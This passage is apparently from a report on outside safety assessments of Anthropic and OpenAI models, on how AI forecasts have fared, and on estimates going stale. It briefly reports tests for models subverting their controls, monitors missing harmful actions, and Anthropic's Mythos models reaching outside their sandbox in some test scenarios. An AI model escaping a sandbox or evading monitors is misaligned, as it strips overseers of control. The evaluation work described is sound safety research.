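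The access still changed what the public knew. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version of the same document, Anthropic considered it plausible that the factor was above 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

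OpenAI signed up four assessors on 16 November: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Their terms are narrower, as a comparison of three of the arrangements shows:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| What they may see | Roughly what Anthropic's risk teams see | Selected models, training data and monitoring systems | A handful of models, their raw reasoning, and selected tests and transcripts |
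| What they may not publish | Information in predefined sensitive categories | Confidential information, or staff statements that OpenAI will not confirm and Apollo cannot establish independently | Confidential information, or any results on models used only inside OpenAI |

Apollo Research will look for signs that models try to subvert the controls on them, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). METR will search OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards, for misbehaviour that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but considers the programme a retreat from the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September.

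In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), critics object that none of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seem able to talk to staff. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them over time.

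For a risk model of loss of control, the most valuable result would be the share of harmful actions that a company's monitors miss, along with the number of transcripts they checked. METR's work at OpenAI could supply part of this. The restriction on internal-only models is a serious gap, because companies usually use their newest models internally before anyone else can. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings. The board could therefore receive a failure rate that nobody outside can check. Transluce will at least report which requests for access OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

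### How forecasts about AI have fared

Where nobody can measure a value, analysts rely on expert judgement, and past forecasts can show whose judgement has been good. In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the public were furthest off. AI experts did better but still underestimated progress, while company leaders slightly overestimated it. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count they had reached $100 billion by July. Todd had been more bullish than most, but even he had predicted a top score of only 32% on a hard mathematics benchmark by the end of the year, and the best models had reached 94% by September.

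The Forecasting Research Institute found the same pattern when it scored its 2022 tournament. The superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists had given it 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. But participants who did well on the short-term questions did not give consistently higher or lower estimates of existential risk than the others, so their accuracy did little to settle which view of the risk was right.

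Part of the problem is that catastrophe forecasts take a long time to test. The Olympiad result favoured the specialists over the superforecasters by a factor of 3.7 (8.6 divided by 2.3). If one person puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.3% a year and another puts it at 3%, ten years without a catastrophe would favour the first person by a factor of only about 1.3. It would take 48 years without a catastrophe to separate their forecasts as clearly as the single Olympiad question separated the specialists from the superforecasters.

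Forecasting catastrophes also requires knowledge that predicting test scores does not, such as how quickly hospitals install software updates or how many people want to start an epidemic. In biology, forecasters expected AI to match expert virologists years later than it did, and forecasters in a later survey overestimated how much it would help beginners in the laboratory. Raising all forecasts about AI to correct for the first error would have made the second one worse.

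Questions about intermediate events would be a better test. Forecasters could estimate next year's ransomware losses, the number of incidents that companies report to California, or the share of planted attacks that a monitor will catch. These forecasts would relate more directly to harm, and researchers could score them within a year or two.

### When a base rate goes stale

New evidence can also make a number less reliable. METR estimates that Anthropic's models have improved on well-specified tasks 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). The estimate is based on a broad index of benchmark scores. At that rate, a year-old measurement of what Anthropic's models can do is about as outdated as a two-year-old one used to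 be. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4.

More data from last year does not resolve uncertainty about how new models will change the incident rate. Suppose companies recorded 40 incidents last year and expect their agents to work the same number of hours next year. If the underlying rate has not changed, the 90% interval for the expected number of incidents runs from about 30 to 52. If new models could have halved or tripled the rate, the plausible range widens to between 15 and 156. Ten times as many hours of old records at the same rate would narrow that range only to about 18 to 130, because nearly all of the remaining uncertainty is about how much the new models have changed the rate.

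A measured behaviour can become more or less common over time. The share of test scenarios in which Anthropic's Mythos models reached outside their sandbox fell from 39% to 3.1% between two versions, so an analyst who relied on the older figure would have greatly overestimated how often the newer version did this. Capability and harm can also change at different speeds. A model that writes exploits twice as well does not necessarily double the losses from cybercrime, since criminals may take months to adopt it and defenders can use it too.

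Analysts can publish the conditions under which an estimate expires. For example, an estimate of ransomware losses could lapse once an AI solves every benchmark task in the estimate's risk model, or once an AI that anyone can download matches the one the experts had in mind. Analysts would have needed to review the forecast date for elite exploits as soon as Anthropic previewed Claude Mythos in April 2026.
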